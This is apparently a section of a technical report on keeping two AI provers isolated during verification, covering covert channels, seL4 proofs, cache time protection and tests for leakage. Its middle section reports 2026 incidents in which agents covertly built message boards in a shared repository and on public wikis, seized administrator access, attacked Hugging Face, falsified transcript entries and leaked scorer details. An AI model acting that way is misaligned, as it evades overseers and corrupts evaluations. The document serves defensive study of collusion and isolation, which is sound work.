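Other customers' requests also affect response times, which can obscure the signal. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) is about how this competition between requests makes the signal unreliable. The verifier can't rely on a busy server as a defence, though, because it doesn't control how much traffic other customers send.

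A verifier who rents a whole server keeps other customers off it, but also removes the traffic that would have obscured a signal between the provers. Two provers alone on a machine may therefore have the clearest channel of all.

### Measured rates between virtual machines

Security researchers have been measuring channels through hardware for longer. *Improving Hard Disk Contention-based Covert Channel in Cloud Computing Environment* (2014) lists early results for channels between virtual machines on the same computer through the processor cache, processor load and shared memory. *Detection of Information leakage in cloud* (2015) describes a memory-bus channel by Wu and colleagues that could carry a thousand-byte secret key in under three minutes.

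*Osiris* (2021) compares faster channels between processor cores and adds one that uses the processor's built-in random-number generator. This new channel also ran between two virtual machines in Amazon's cloud. *Bankrupt Covert Channel* (2020) tested a channel between servers across the network of CloudLab, a public cloud for research. The last column of the table is each rate multiplied by ten minutes, with no allowance for errors.

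| What the two sides shared | Bits per second | Error rate | Bits sent in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor cache (early test) | 0.2 | Not given | 120 |
| Processor load | 2 | Not given | 1,200 |
| Shared memory | 80 | Not given | 48,000 |
| Memory bus (Wu and colleagues) | Over 100 | Not given | Over 60,000 |
| Memory bus (one channel in *Osiris*) | 480 | 5.46% | 288,000 |
| Memory bus (another channel in *Osiris*) | 747 | 0.09% | 448,200 |
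| Random-number generator | Up to 1,000 | As low as 0% | Up to 600,000 |
| Network, slower setting | 51,000 | 3.2% | 30.6 million |
| Network, faster setting | 74,000 | 17.8% | 44.4 million |

Errors can make a faster setting carry less information than a slower one. If the network channel's errors are independent and affect zeros and ones equally, the faster setting can reliably carry about 24,000 bits per second and the slower one about 41,000.

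Some channels depend on a particular processor flaw. *ZombieLoad* (2019) demonstrated one between virtual machines on the same physical core, both in a laboratory and in a public cloud. Other channels use ordinary processor features, and closing one may leave another open. The random-number channel in *Osiris* kept working under existing cache-partitioning methods because it doesn't use the memory system.

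In all these experiments, people chose the shared resource, wrote the programs at both ends and tuned them. The results show that a channel exists and can carry at least the measured amount of data. The experiments did not test whether an AI model would find such a channel, or use it without being asked.

Two reports from late 2026 address that question more directly. In an OpenAI test, agents told to communicate across isolated virtual machines did so, mostly after the testers had pointed them to the channel or given them a protocol. A separate, contrived demonstration showed that two models on one inference server could exchange signals. Neither is evidence that models would do this unprompted during a verification protocol.

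Whether that gap matters depends on what the verifier claims. The mathematical guarantee covers every strategy the provers might use, so an open channel weakens it even if no model has ever shown a tendency to signal. A verifier that only estimates how likely its provers are to cheat can take their behaviour into account, but it then relies on evidence about the models instead of on the proof.

### Why bits per second is the wrong yardstick

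Official tolerance for slow covert channels goes back at least to the US Defense Department's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria of December 1985. One chapter, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, calls a rate above 100 bits per second "high" because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It considers channels below one bit per second acceptable in most environments. It also advises that systems be able, where possible, to record use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

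These limits were set out of concern for secret files, which take a long time to leak at one bit per second. They also take into account that slowing a channel usually slows the whole system. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) gives the example of a database that makes a change only if every user with a copy agrees. One user can signal to the requester by refusing the change. The system can hide the signal by adding random refusals, but these delay everyone's work.

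By their formulas, the channel's capacity falls from one bit per vote to about 0.15 if there are thirteen other users who each refuse 10% of the time. A change then needs nearly five attempts on average in normal use, when nobody is signalling.

A verification protocol has much less to leak than a database of secret files. A channel carrying one bit per second leaks 600 bits in ten minutes, and under the general bound, a verifier would need about 4,800 extra rounds of the four-vertex colouring protocol to offset them. More bits leak during those extra rounds. Each round offsets about an eighth of a bit, so at this rate extra rounds help only if each takes less than about an eighth of a second, and language models rarely answer that fast.

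Even the lowest of the 1985 thresholds, one bit every ten seconds, allows too much leakage. If a protocol runs sixty rounds in ten minutes, each round lasts ten seconds, so dishonest provers can send one bit per round, which is all they need to pass every time.

A channel's *capacity* is the highest rate it can sustain in the long run. Moskowitz and Kang pointed out that a channel with zero capacity can still carry a short message. In one of their imaginary channels, the first bit takes one unit of time, the second takes two, the third four, and so on. Its capacity is zero because n bits take 2^n − 1 units, yet the first four bits arrive without error in 15 units. Another of their examples sends 100 bits in the first instant and only noise from then on, so its capacity is also zero.

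They proposed that designers state, alongside capacity, the length, speed and accuracy of the messages they can tolerate. For the four-vertex colouring protocol, even one bit arriving within a round is too much if it is right more than 87.5% of the time, since provers with a less reliable signal do better by ignoring it. The network channel's faster setting is 82.2% accurate, just below that threshold for a bit sent once. But at 74,000 bits per second, the provers could send the same bit thousands of times before the verifier expected an answer, to make it more reliable.

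## Incident reports of separated agents that found each other

People set up both ends of those hardware channels, but in May 2026 agents at OpenAI began leaving messages for one another without such help. (An agent is a model that runs programs and uses tools over many steps.) OpenAI had meant to keep their runs apart, and nobody had asked them to communicate. They left the notes in a place that many runs could reach, the simplest of the leaks Lampson described in 1973.

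### One repository for many runs

OpenAI described the case in a technical report in August 2026. Each training or evaluation run had its own container, and network rules limited what the container could reach. But agents often have to install software, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a program that stores software packages, and gave many of the runs the same credential for it. The containers kept agents out of one another's files, but agents in those runs could all read the package repository and, as it turned out, write to it.

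On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, and left a note in the repository asking for it. From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own. According to OpenAI, they used only the credential it had given them and exploited no vulnerability.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
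|---|---|
| 12–13 May | An agent leaves the first note; others find such notes and add requests |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules |
| 17 June | First confirmed two-way exchange on a second copy of the repository |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the message board; on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
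| 4 July | Heavy use by agents makes the repository unavailable |
| 5–6 July | Staff discover that agents have gained administrator control, rebuild the repository, remove the shared credential from new runs and restrict requests |
| 7 July | Evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board in the rebuilt repository |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets |
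| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the evaluation and disable 311 package collections that agents had used for messages |

Some staff knew about the board well before the outage, and the responders of 27 June recognised it as an improvised message board. But OpenAI writes that when the repository failed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the board or of what the communication meant. They seem to have treated the matter as a break-in when making repairs. They closed the route to administrator control, and the rebuild erased the old messages.

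But the new runs could still reach a common repository. The first agents in the outside investigators' records started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and OpenAI dates the first confirmed message on the new board to 16:01 the next day, about nineteen hours later. An agent could leave a message using only the permissions it needed to install packages.

Giving each prover its own credential helps a verifier tell which prover did what, but it doesn't isolate the provers if one can still change something that another can read.

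### How much passed, and how well anyone knows

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) deals mainly with the second board. The agents on it were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of these agents. About 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of those 1,200 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

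Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board. Three hours later, the totals had reached 76 agents and 1,953 messages.

A verifier could not make up for leakage on this scale by asking more questions. If each of the 70,000 items carried one bit, the 2^ℓ bound would require about 560,000 extra rounds of the four-vertex colouring protocol. Two provers could cheat with far less leakage. Agents on the board often named themselves after their tasks, so a reader could learn an agent's task from its name alone. The equivalent in the colouring protocol would be a prover naming its vertex, which is more information than the provers need to pass every round.

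METR is frank about the limits of its evidence:

- OpenAI set the scope and the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material came from 7 July or later. The training runs of May were out of scope, so the early part of the timeline rests on OpenAI's own account. METR saw one transcript from before the rebuild, in which an agent comes across a message board.
- The team had six days on OpenAI's premises and could not search its systems directly. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, the removals did not affect its conclusions.
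- Some data were missing. METR sampled 100 messages and traced 99 to an agent in its roughly 1,300 transcripts, though six of those only indirectly. Many transcripts lacked some activity, so METR puts its coverage at a little over 90%. About 7% contained entries that agents had falsified, all of them in small tests as far as METR could tell.
- The transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR left most of the analysis to instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR could not rule out that it had misrepresented what it read.

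The message count comes from the repository's stored entries, which METR sorted largely by fixed patterns in the text. Statements about why agents did things depend much more on the judgement of the models that read the transcripts. The count is incomplete because agents also used other parts of the repository and some outside services, though METR thinks these carried a small minority of the traffic.

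Others objected to METR's arrangement with OpenAI. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) reports that Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, thought OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out that METR depends on OpenAI for continued access. METR acknowledges that it made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators, but stands by its conclusions.

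### What the agents knew before anyone wrote

The agents found signs of each other before they exchanged any messages on the second board. The repository kept a record of packages it had recently fetched, so agents could see that others were installing software at the same time. METR paraphrases one agent as noting that other users' activity was visible in the cache, and that this was important.

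Information was already leaking at that point, by the definition of isolation. Suppose a verifier asks instance A about one of 64 programs, and A has to install a set of packages that only that program needs. If instance B can see what the repository has just delivered, it can tell which program A is working on. B has then received six bits of information, although A sent no message and may not know that B exists, so even a monitor that read every message would miss the leak.

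Agents could then use messages to look for others with the same task. METR describes agents that called each other "exact duplicates" and formed teams to solve the task or to cheat on it. In one case, an agent arrived about ten hours after the main board started, with the same task as the board's founder and much more of its computing budget left. It asked for and received the founder's notes, and concluded from them that it didn't need to inspect one piece of code because the founder had already done so.

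This would ruin a cross-check, which depends on two instances attempting the same question separately. Here the second instance reused results from the first. If the founder had made a mistake about that code, its duplicate would have repeated it, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation.

METR also often saw agents understand messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own. It suggests that instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks already share much of the context. This similarity also helped the receivers in Shirnin and Kudelya's word game.

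In these transcripts, the separated agents mostly shared what they found, without any clear benefit to their own task. Some risked failing so that they could learn something for the others, and a few arranged for information about the automatic scorer to reach the board after they had submitted their answers. A verifier gives away the same kind of feedback when it announces its verdict before questioning the next pair of provers.

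METR found between three and six agents that thought of warning a human, but none of them did. The agents were not opponents, so this is weak evidence about a debate in which one side gains from exposing the other. Still, a verifier should not rely on one prover to report that another has tried to contact it.

### What training left behind

The old messages continued to affect models that had trained while the board existed, even after the messages were deleted. OpenAI reports that the agents behind the new board on 8 July were instances of a research model whose training had overlapped with the first board. When OpenAI later reviewed that model's written reasoning, it found that agents had occasionally learned during training to use improvised channels, and that rewards had reinforced the habit. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant,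 but there was a sharp rise in more serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents should not have had.

The soundness bounds still hold when the instances share knowledge through their weights, as they do for any other preparation, but not when the instances have a channel between them. Training can teach both instances where to look for such a channel. If a verifier wipes its file store between sessions and then questions the same model, the model will still have the habit of checking for notes there.

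It is uncertain how much the earlier board contributed. OpenAI thinks training probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents, but it did not compare the model with one trained without such channels. METR did not investigate training. Its records show that agents started one board on 8 July and that about five hours later another agent, unaware of it, started the one that became the main board, so the second board was not simply a continuation of the first.

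OpenAI objects to agents on independent tasks communicating by means it had not provided, but not to communication between agents in general. It trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and believes they improvised other channels because they generalised from that training. This position is sensible for ordinary work, where users often want cooperation. In a verification protocol, however, even a friendly exchange of notes removes the guarantee, so two copies of a model trained to cooperate readily with each other may make poor provers.

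### Posts on a public wiki

Other agents left their messages on the open web. In late August 2026, researchers Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd were looking for signs of unauthorised AI activity when they found thousands of odd edits on DSE wiki, a German-language site for programmers. Otherwise, the site had received about twenty edits in a decade, all from people.

The findings on collusion.wiki include about 18,000 posts by agents under more than 3,700 names. The posts concern web research tasks, usually with five questions each. An agent had plenty of time for the first question and for a pause after it, but sometimes little more than a minute for each later question. Agents began posting useful links on 24 May. From 16 June they asked each other for answers and pooled their results, making about 13,000 edits in a week. When the site's administrator started deleting pages, one agent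 made a backup page that the deletions would reach last.

Many of these agents received questions that others had already answered, and they sought to find out what they would be asked next. If a verifier reuses questions, instances could likewise find answers that earlier instances wrote down, even if those instances no longer exist.

Von Arx and Slade Byrd are careful to separate what the logs contain from what they infer:

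| What they observed | What they inferred |
|---|---|
| Many names referred to OpenAI, and 98.5% of the wiki edits came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI uses | The agents were OpenAI's |
| Thousands of agents ran for about six weeks on tasks that the researchers could not find in public | OpenAI was running them internally, for training or testing |
| The posts describe read-only web access and ways around it | OpenAI meant the agents to read the web but not to write to it |
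| Visitors from addresses registered to OpenAI arrived from 21 June, and the edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a few on 1 and 2 July | Employees found out and intervened |

They had no access to the agents' private reasoning. Anyone can choose a name or rent a Microsoft server, so neither of the first two observations would be convincing alone. But the two made a good case together with the visits from OpenAI's addresses.

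OpenAI confirmed the main inference on 5 September, saying that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). The company called this misalignment, meaning that the agents had not followed human intentions. Nolan adds that OpenAI did not say in the statement when it had learned of the activity, and that the European Commission confirmed receiving an incident report about the wiki.

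The researchers also believed these agents were distinct from the ones that attacked Hugging Face. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, OpenAI also called the two cases unrelated and disputed that using the wiki amounted to hacking. The same kind of behaviour therefore appeared in at least two separate sets of runs. METR also mentions reports of other companies' agents improvising message boards.

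Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents accessed more websites to communicate than originally believed* relays Reuters' account of several independent investigations that soon turned up more sites, estimated at between 18 and 23. The investigators matched usernames, timestamps, identical strings of text and the same obscure research questions. The sites included old wikis, abandoned personal pages, text-storage services and link shorteners. These matches are weaker evidence than the wiki logs, and OpenAI has not said how many sites its agents used.

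Agents often left little on any one site. Fortune (2026) reports close to 30 edits on a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher, and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. At Vanderbilt University, a public log recorded agents' search queries, which would have revealed what those agents were working on whether or not they meant to leave a message.

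Read-only web access evidently gave these agents some way to write. A verifier that lets provers search the web during questioning would have to assume that they can write too, and it can't inspect every site they might both visit.

### Impossible tasks and false claims

In all of these runs, OpenAI was training its models or measuring their abilities. No verifier was comparing answers, and no agent was trying to get a false claim past a cross-examination. The agents had tools and network connections that the provers in the colouring protocol would not have, and some ran for days. OpenAI found that agents given more room to reason were more likely to join the message board, so a short exchange of text offers much less opportunity for such contact.

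Many of the agents also had tasks they could not complete. The agent that wrote the first note in May needed a file it could not obtain. In OpenAI's tests, no model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more than forty times as likely to be discussed as one of the others. METR likewise found that the agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had an impossible task.

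Agents with reasonable tasks might have left the repository alone. But a prover defending a false claim also has an impossible task. If a model tends to search its surroundings when it finds no legitimate way to succeed, it will do so in the sessions where the verifier most needs isolation.

The groups in these reports were also much larger than a pair of provers. Most of the 1,200 agents found a message board that was already in use rather than starting one. If one agent in 10,000 would start a board unprompted, the chance that at least one does so is about 86% among 20,000 agents but only 0.02% with two provers, and the second prover would still have to find the message. A verifier therefore cannot use these reports to estimate how often a single pair would succeed. Two instances with the same weights may well think of the same place to look, but none of the reports measures how often they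 do.

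## How sandboxing and monitoring enforce isolation, and how well

The agents behind the message boards ran in separate containers, but all of them could write to the same package store. A verifier would want to find shared storage like this before questioning begins. Security researchers have had systematic ways to look for it since the early 1980s, and they have proved that programs on one small operating system cannot signal to each other through stored data. Signaling through timing is much harder to control, and the evidence about language models comes almost entirely from tests.

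### Noninterference

In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer formally defined the goal as *noninterference*. On a computer that holds both secret and public data, what users with access to the secrets do must not affect what other users see.

For two provers A and B, let a stand for A's question and whatever A does with it, b for the same on B's side, and r for the session's random numbers. Let O_B(a, b, r) be everything B can observe, including when each thing happens. A does not interfere with B if

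O_B(a, b, r) = O_B(a′, b, r)

for all possible a, a′, b and r. If the provers run at the same time, the equation must also hold with their roles exchanged.

This is the definition of isolation written as an equation. Because it compares observations for the same r, it also rules out the scrambled replies of the CHSH example.

The equation doesn't limit what the provers know beforehand. This is a gap when protecting military secrets, because a secret already on the public side when the computer starts can come out without violating the equation. It doesn't harm a verifier, because the soundness bounds already allow for any preparation.

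### Listing what two instances share

*Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (Kemmerer, 1983) describes a way to find places where the equation might fail. The analyst draws a table with a row for each attribute of a shared resource that more than one program can change or inspect, and a column for each operation the programs can perform. An R in a cell means that the operation reveals something about the attribute, and an M means that it modifies the attribute.

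Here is a small matrix for two instances that share a package store, a search tool and an inference server (the program that runs the model). The instances can perform every operation except rebuilding the search index, which the search service does automatically every hour.

| Shared attribute | Install a package | Upload a file | Run a search | Rebuild the index | Generate text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
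| Files in the package store | R | M | (R) | R | |
| Record of recent downloads | R, M | | | | |
| Search index | | | R | M | |
| Searches left in the allowance | | | R, M | | |
| Prompt cache | | | | | R, M |
| Load on the server | | | | | R, M |
| Model weights | | | | | R |

The R in brackets marks an indirect flow. A search reads the index, not the package store, but the hourly rebuild copies information from the store into the index. An instance could therefore find another's note by searching, even without access to the store. Under Kemmerer's rule for catching such cases, whenever an operation reads an attribute, the analyst finds the operations that modify that attribute and adds everything they read to the first operation's reads. The analyst repeats this until no new entries appear.

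The model weights drop out because both instances read them and neither can change them. The other six rows are candidates. For a candidate to be a storage channel, Kemmerer requires four things:

- Both programs have access to the same attribute.
- The sender can make it change.
- The receiver can detect the change.
- The two have some way to start and to keep their actions in order.

A timing channel also needs a shared attribute and a way to keep signals in order, but here the receiver must have a clock, and the sender must be able to change how long the receiver waits. Kemmerer leaves it to the analyst's imagination and insight to work out how the signals could be kept in order. A verifier should assume that the provers can do this, because they may have agreed on a plan and can tell from the protocol which round they are in.

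Kemmerer acknowledges that the method can miss channels. A table based on an English description will not contain everything in the program code, so he recommends repeating the analysis as a design develops. An analyst working from a package store's manual could easily leave out the record of recent downloads, through which some of the agents first noticed each other.

Kemmerer also assumed one processor running one program at a time, but an inference server processes many requests together. The UT Austin lecture notes *Detecting Covert Channels* go further and say the method works only for storage channels. Kemmerer's conditions for timing channels suggest otherwise, though a single row for "load" hides many caches, queues and buses.

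Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987) applied both noninterference and the matrix to the design of a real system, Honeywell's Secure Ada Target, to compare their strengths and weaknesses. Both methods are still taught. Course slides from UC Davis (2026) list them among four ways to detect covert channels, and recommend eliminating a channel if possible and otherwise reducing its bandwidth as much as possible. Reducing the bandwidth is only useful to a verifier if the verifier can also state how much information may still get through.

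### Matching safeguards to routes

Each safeguard in the next table removes one of Kemmerer's conditions or stops the verifier from carrying information itself.

| Safeguard | What it closes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A private, read-only snapshot of the store for each instance | Files, record of downloads | A writable name, log or counter |
| Separate credentials and caches | Search allowance, prompt cache | Competition for the same hardware |
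| Recorded tool replies | Search index, live websites | Requests that nobody foresaw |
| Collecting all answers before releasing any | Messages through the verifier's comments, verdicts and follow-ups | The time of release |
| Release at fixed times | Signals by delay | Late answers |
| Fresh instances, run one after another | Server load, and any flow back to the first instance | Whatever the first instance leaves behind |

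"Read-only" has to cover more than file contents. After OpenAI rebuilt its package store in July 2026, agents wrote their new notes in folder names. If each instance has its own copy, the verifier doesn't have to think of every such place, because neither instance can see changes made in the other's copy.

The verifier replaces the live search tool with recorded replies. Before questioning starts, it runs the searches it expects the instances to need and saves the results. Each search an instance makes then returns either a saved result or a standard refusal. The verifier must not add results during the session. If it ran a missing search for instance A and saved the result, instance B could make the same search, get a result instead of a refusal, and learn that A had asked for it.

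Fixed release times matter most when the verifier questions the provers in turn. Suppose a session starts on the hour and prover 2 gets its question as soon as prover 1 answers. Prover 1 can then signal to prover 2 by choosing when to answer. If prover 2 has a clock and can tell sixty starting times apart, the delay carries log₂ 60, or about 5.9, bits. The delay carries no information if prover 2's question always goes out at twenty past. The verifier should count a late answer from prover 1 as a failure and still send the second question on time, since cancelling or postponing it would also be a signal.

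In the colouring protocol, where both questions go out together, a delay can affect only the next round, which has new questions.

Running fresh instances one after another stops them from signalling through server load. Any other leakage can then flow only from the earlier instance to the later one, so the theorem for forward-only communication applies. The verifier must draw both questions before the first interview, or it will carry information forward itself.

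### A kernel with a proof

All of these safeguards rely on the operating system to keep programs apart. Its core, the *kernel*, decides when each program runs and which memory it may use. In 1981 John Rushby proposed the *separation kernel*, which makes programs on one computer behave as though they were on separate computers connected only by deliberately provided communication lines.

The best evidence that software can enforce isolation comes from seL4, a small general-purpose kernel. *seL4* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) describes a proof that the kernel enforces a form of noninterference. The proof is machine-checked and covers the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code, not just a simplified description of it. It assumes that all other software is malicious and works together once the system has started. A verifier must make the same assumption about dishonest provers.

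When the computer starts, an initial program divides the memory into partitions, hands out unforgeable permissions, and deletes itself. The kernel then runs the partitions in a fixed rotation, each for a fixed length of time, so nothing a partition does affects which one runs next. The proof establishes that at each step a partition receives only the information that the chosen rules allow. It also covers one-way connections, in which a partition lets another read some of its memory but receives no information in return. A prover could therefore pass its answers to a verifier's partition and receive nothing back.

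The work uncovered channels that surprised longtime seL4 users. One arose because the kernel deletes an object only when the last permission to use it disappears. A program that gave up its own permission could find out whether a program in another partition still had one. Murray and colleagues closed this channel by requiring the initial program to keep a spare copy of every permission that crosses a boundary, where no partition can reach it.

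The project took about 51 person-months. It built on an earlier proof that the kernel does what its specification says, which had taken some 25 person-years.

The 2013 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and 450 lines of low-level code were correct. Murray and Sewell (2013) extended the security theorems to the compiled machine code, which removed the need to trust the compiler. Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a program that sets up partitions automatically, which helps because the theorem holds only if the system starts in the right configuration.

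The hardware assumption is harder to remove. If a chip had extra registers that the kernel never touched, one partition could leave data in them for the next, and the theorem would still hold for the model of the chip used in the proof.

The seL4 proof could apply to the sandbox where a prover runs its tools, but not to an ordinary server that generates the prover's text. The proof covers only a single processor and does not allow devices direct access to memory, which is how accelerators normally get their data.

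Under the theorem, information can also pass from A to B through the verifier's partition if the rules let A write to the verifier and the verifier write to B. A kernel cannot distinguish a harmless question from a follow-up shaped by the other prover's answer.

The largest omission in Murray and colleagues' verification of seL4 is timing. In the version they verified, a program can make a kernel request just before its time slice ends. The kernel finishes the request before it switches, so the next partition starts late. Heiser and Klein (2019) state in *Can We Prove Time Protection?* that the verification has no concept of time and so cannot support any claim about timing channels.

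### Protecting time as well as memory

Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, added defences against timing channels to the seL4 kernel. Programs that take turns on one processor core affect each other's speed because each leaves traces in the core's caches and in the circuits that predict what a program will do next. A kernel can remove these traces by *flushing* the caches each time it switches programs, or give each program its own part of a cache.

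A kernel can divide a cache between programs because each page of memory can occupy only certain places in it. Pages that compete for the same places have the same *colour*, and the kernel gives different programs pages of different colours. The number of colours is the cache size divided by the page size and by the number of places where any one item can go. On the Intel processor tested, an 8 MiB cache with 16 such places and 4 KiB pages has 128 colours. The smallest data cache, at 32 KiB with 8 places, has only one, so the kernel cannot divide it and has to flush it instead.

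Ge and colleagues set five requirements:

- The kernel flushes everything on the core that it cannot divide.
- Each program gets its own copy of the kernel, because the kernel's code also leaves traces in the cache.
- Access to the little kernel data that remains shared must be predictable enough that it cannot carry a signal.
- Every flush appears to take the same time. Otherwise its length would show how much data the last program had changed.
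- A program cannot set a timer or device to interrupt another program's turn.

To measure leakage, the researchers had a sender choose symbols at random while a receiver timed its own work. They then estimated, from a large sample, how many bits the timings revealed about the symbols. Random variation makes this estimate positive even when nothing leaks, so they also shuffled the data to pair each timing with a random symbol and estimated the leakage again. They did this a hundred times to find the highest estimate that chance would plausibly produce.

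The table has a selection of their results, in thousandths of a bit per use of the channel.

| What carried the signal | Processor | Unprotected | Protected | Highest value expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The kernel's own code in the cache | Intel | 790 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Smallest data cache | Intel | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Second-level cache | Intel | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
| Smallest data cache | Arm | 2,000 | 30.2 | 39.7 |
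| Length of the flush, seen as a gap between turns | Arm | 1,400 | 210 | 237.2 |

Protection removed nearly all of the leakage, except in the Intel chip's second-level cache. Ge and colleagues suspect a circuit that fetches data before a program requests it. With that circuit switched off, the leakage figure fell to 6.4, compared with 4.1 expected by chance.

Ge and colleagues count anything below one thousandth of a bit as closed or negligible, which is sensible for protecting a password but less so here. At two milliseconds per use, the kernel channel's 0.6 thousandths of a bit amounts to 0.3 bits per second, or 180 bits in ten minutes. The result in the last row is within the range of chance, but that range extends to almost a quarter of a bit, so the test might well have missed a smaller leak. They say that samples can never prove that there is no leak.

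The defences had a modest effect on speed. Switching between programs took about 30 microseconds, up from less than two, whereas flushing every cache took 271 on the Intel chip and 414 on the Arm. With all the defences on and each program running for ten milliseconds at a time, the test programs ran between 5.5% slower and 5.8% faster than without them. Some ran faster because other programs could no longer push their data out of the cache.

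Time protection works against cooperating programs only if they take turns running. Two programs running at once can signal through the connection to main memory, and Ge and colleagues thought that current hardware probably could not prevent this. For cloud computers, where many customers' programs run at the same time, they tried only to stop one customer from spying on another, not to prevent covert channels. A verifier that relies on time protection therefore has to run its provers one at a time.

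Later work moved the flush into hardware. *fence.t* is an instruction for RISC-V, an open processor design, that clears the traces a program leaves on a core. *A Heterogeneous RISC-V based SoC for Secure Nano-UAV Navigation* (2024) reports that, in a test on a fairly simple core, the instruction removed the visible link between a sender's secret and a receiver's timings in one data cache, and added fewer than 320 clock cycles to each switch. *fence.t.s* (Wistoff, Heiser and Benini, 2024) adapts the idea to a faster core that executes instructions out of order and therefore has more state to clear. It reports full protection of that core with a 1.0% loss of performance.

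Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, propose a way to bring timing into the seL4 proofs. If the kernel strictly divides or clears every piece of hardware that affects speed, a timing channel would need some leftover shared state, so researchers can reason about it much as they do about storage. This works only on hardware that lets the kernel identify what needs clearing and clear it. These tests all used ordinary processor cores, but language models usually generate text on accelerators.

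### Planting a secret

A verifier can also test the isolation as a whole, without knowing which channel to look for. It gives instance A a random secret, runs a normal session and then asks instance B for the secret. Both instances should have a reason to succeed, such as a reward, because the test is meant to find out what they can do. If the isolation holds, B does no better than chance.

Suppose the secret is one of a million numbers, so lucky guesses are very rare, and B fails in all of n independent trials. If the true success rate were p, the probability of this would be (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, since ln 0.05 ≈ −3. After 300 failures in 300 trials, the verifier can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%. Tailor uses the same expression to calculate how likely an auditor's spot checks are to miss a given fraction of invalid records.

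If the 300 trials are the verifier's only evidence of isolation, it can't rule out a channel that works in one session out of a hundred and lets the provers pass every round. The verifier can then claim a soundness error of only about 1%, even after the 159 rounds that would bring it below one in a million with perfect isolation. Matching one in a million by this method would take about three million clean trials.

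A test that plants a large secret can also miss a small leak. One bit of information about a number between one and a million only raises B's chance of guessing it to two in a million, yet one bit per round is enough to defeat the colouring protocol. To detect single-bit leaks, a verifier should plant the result of a coin toss instead. The 3/n rule does not apply to that test, because B will be right half the time by luck.

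For the four-vertex graph, a one-bit signal helps the provers only if it is right more than 87.5% of the time. If B names the coin correctly in at most 14 of 20 trials, the verifier can rule out an accuracy that high with 95% confidence. If B is only guessing, it will score in this range about 98% of the time. Weaker signals, which could matter in other protocols, take many more trials to detect. The verifier needs about 600 trials for an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy of 55%. Tailor points out that the number of trials grows with the inverse square of the advantage over guessing, so an accuracy of 52.5% would take about four times as many.

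These calculations apply only to the behaviour the verifier tested. Instances that don't try to signal in the test might do so when they have a false claim to defend, and a change of model, tools or server load can open a route that was closed before. The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, which is false if an instance in the first trial leaves a file that later instances find. Resetting everything between trials prevents this, but the verifier will then miss any channel that provers need several sessions to discover.

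Testers can remove some of the doubt about whether the instances are motivated to signal by replacing them with programs written to signal as hard as possible, as Ge and colleagues did. This test shows whether a particular channel exists, but not whether a model would find another one.

### Admitting only messages in a standard form

Some protocols have to pass text between the provers. Rewriting that text removes signals hidden in the wording, but not those hidden in the choice of content. Tailor's scheme tries to remove both before delivery. Agents fill in a form with fixed fields, and a small checking program lets the message into the conversation only if it meets every rule.

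The checker first puts the message into a standard form. An agent that reports an action, a priority and a decision could hide a bit in the order of those fields, or by writing "notify" where the form expects "report". The checker sorts the fields and rejects words not on its list, so only one version gets through. Where several plans are equally acceptable, a public random number decides between them, so the sender cannot keep retrying to get the one it wants. The checker also confirms that the message follows from the conversation so far, and looks for a proof that the sender kept to the procedure.

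Tailor proves that the total leakage is at most what the permitted content can carry plus what escapes through timing, tools, tokenization and the surroundings. The theorem assumes a limit on this second part, so a verifier would have to establish that limit separately, which for timing involves the same difficulties as before.

In the strictest tests, a program trained to extract the hidden information did no better than one that always guessed the most likely answer. A separate estimate put the leakage at 0.0636 bits at most. If every message leaked that much, 160 messages would leak about ten bits. Another program, which searched for new codes and adapted as it went, gained an advantage of at most 0.05.

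Requiring a proof for every message adds a median delay of 27.5 seconds per message, so sixty rounds would take nearly half an hour even if both provers worked on their proofs at the same time. When Tailor required a proof for only about one message in six, the delay for messages without one fell to a third of a millisecond, though the checker still examined each of them.

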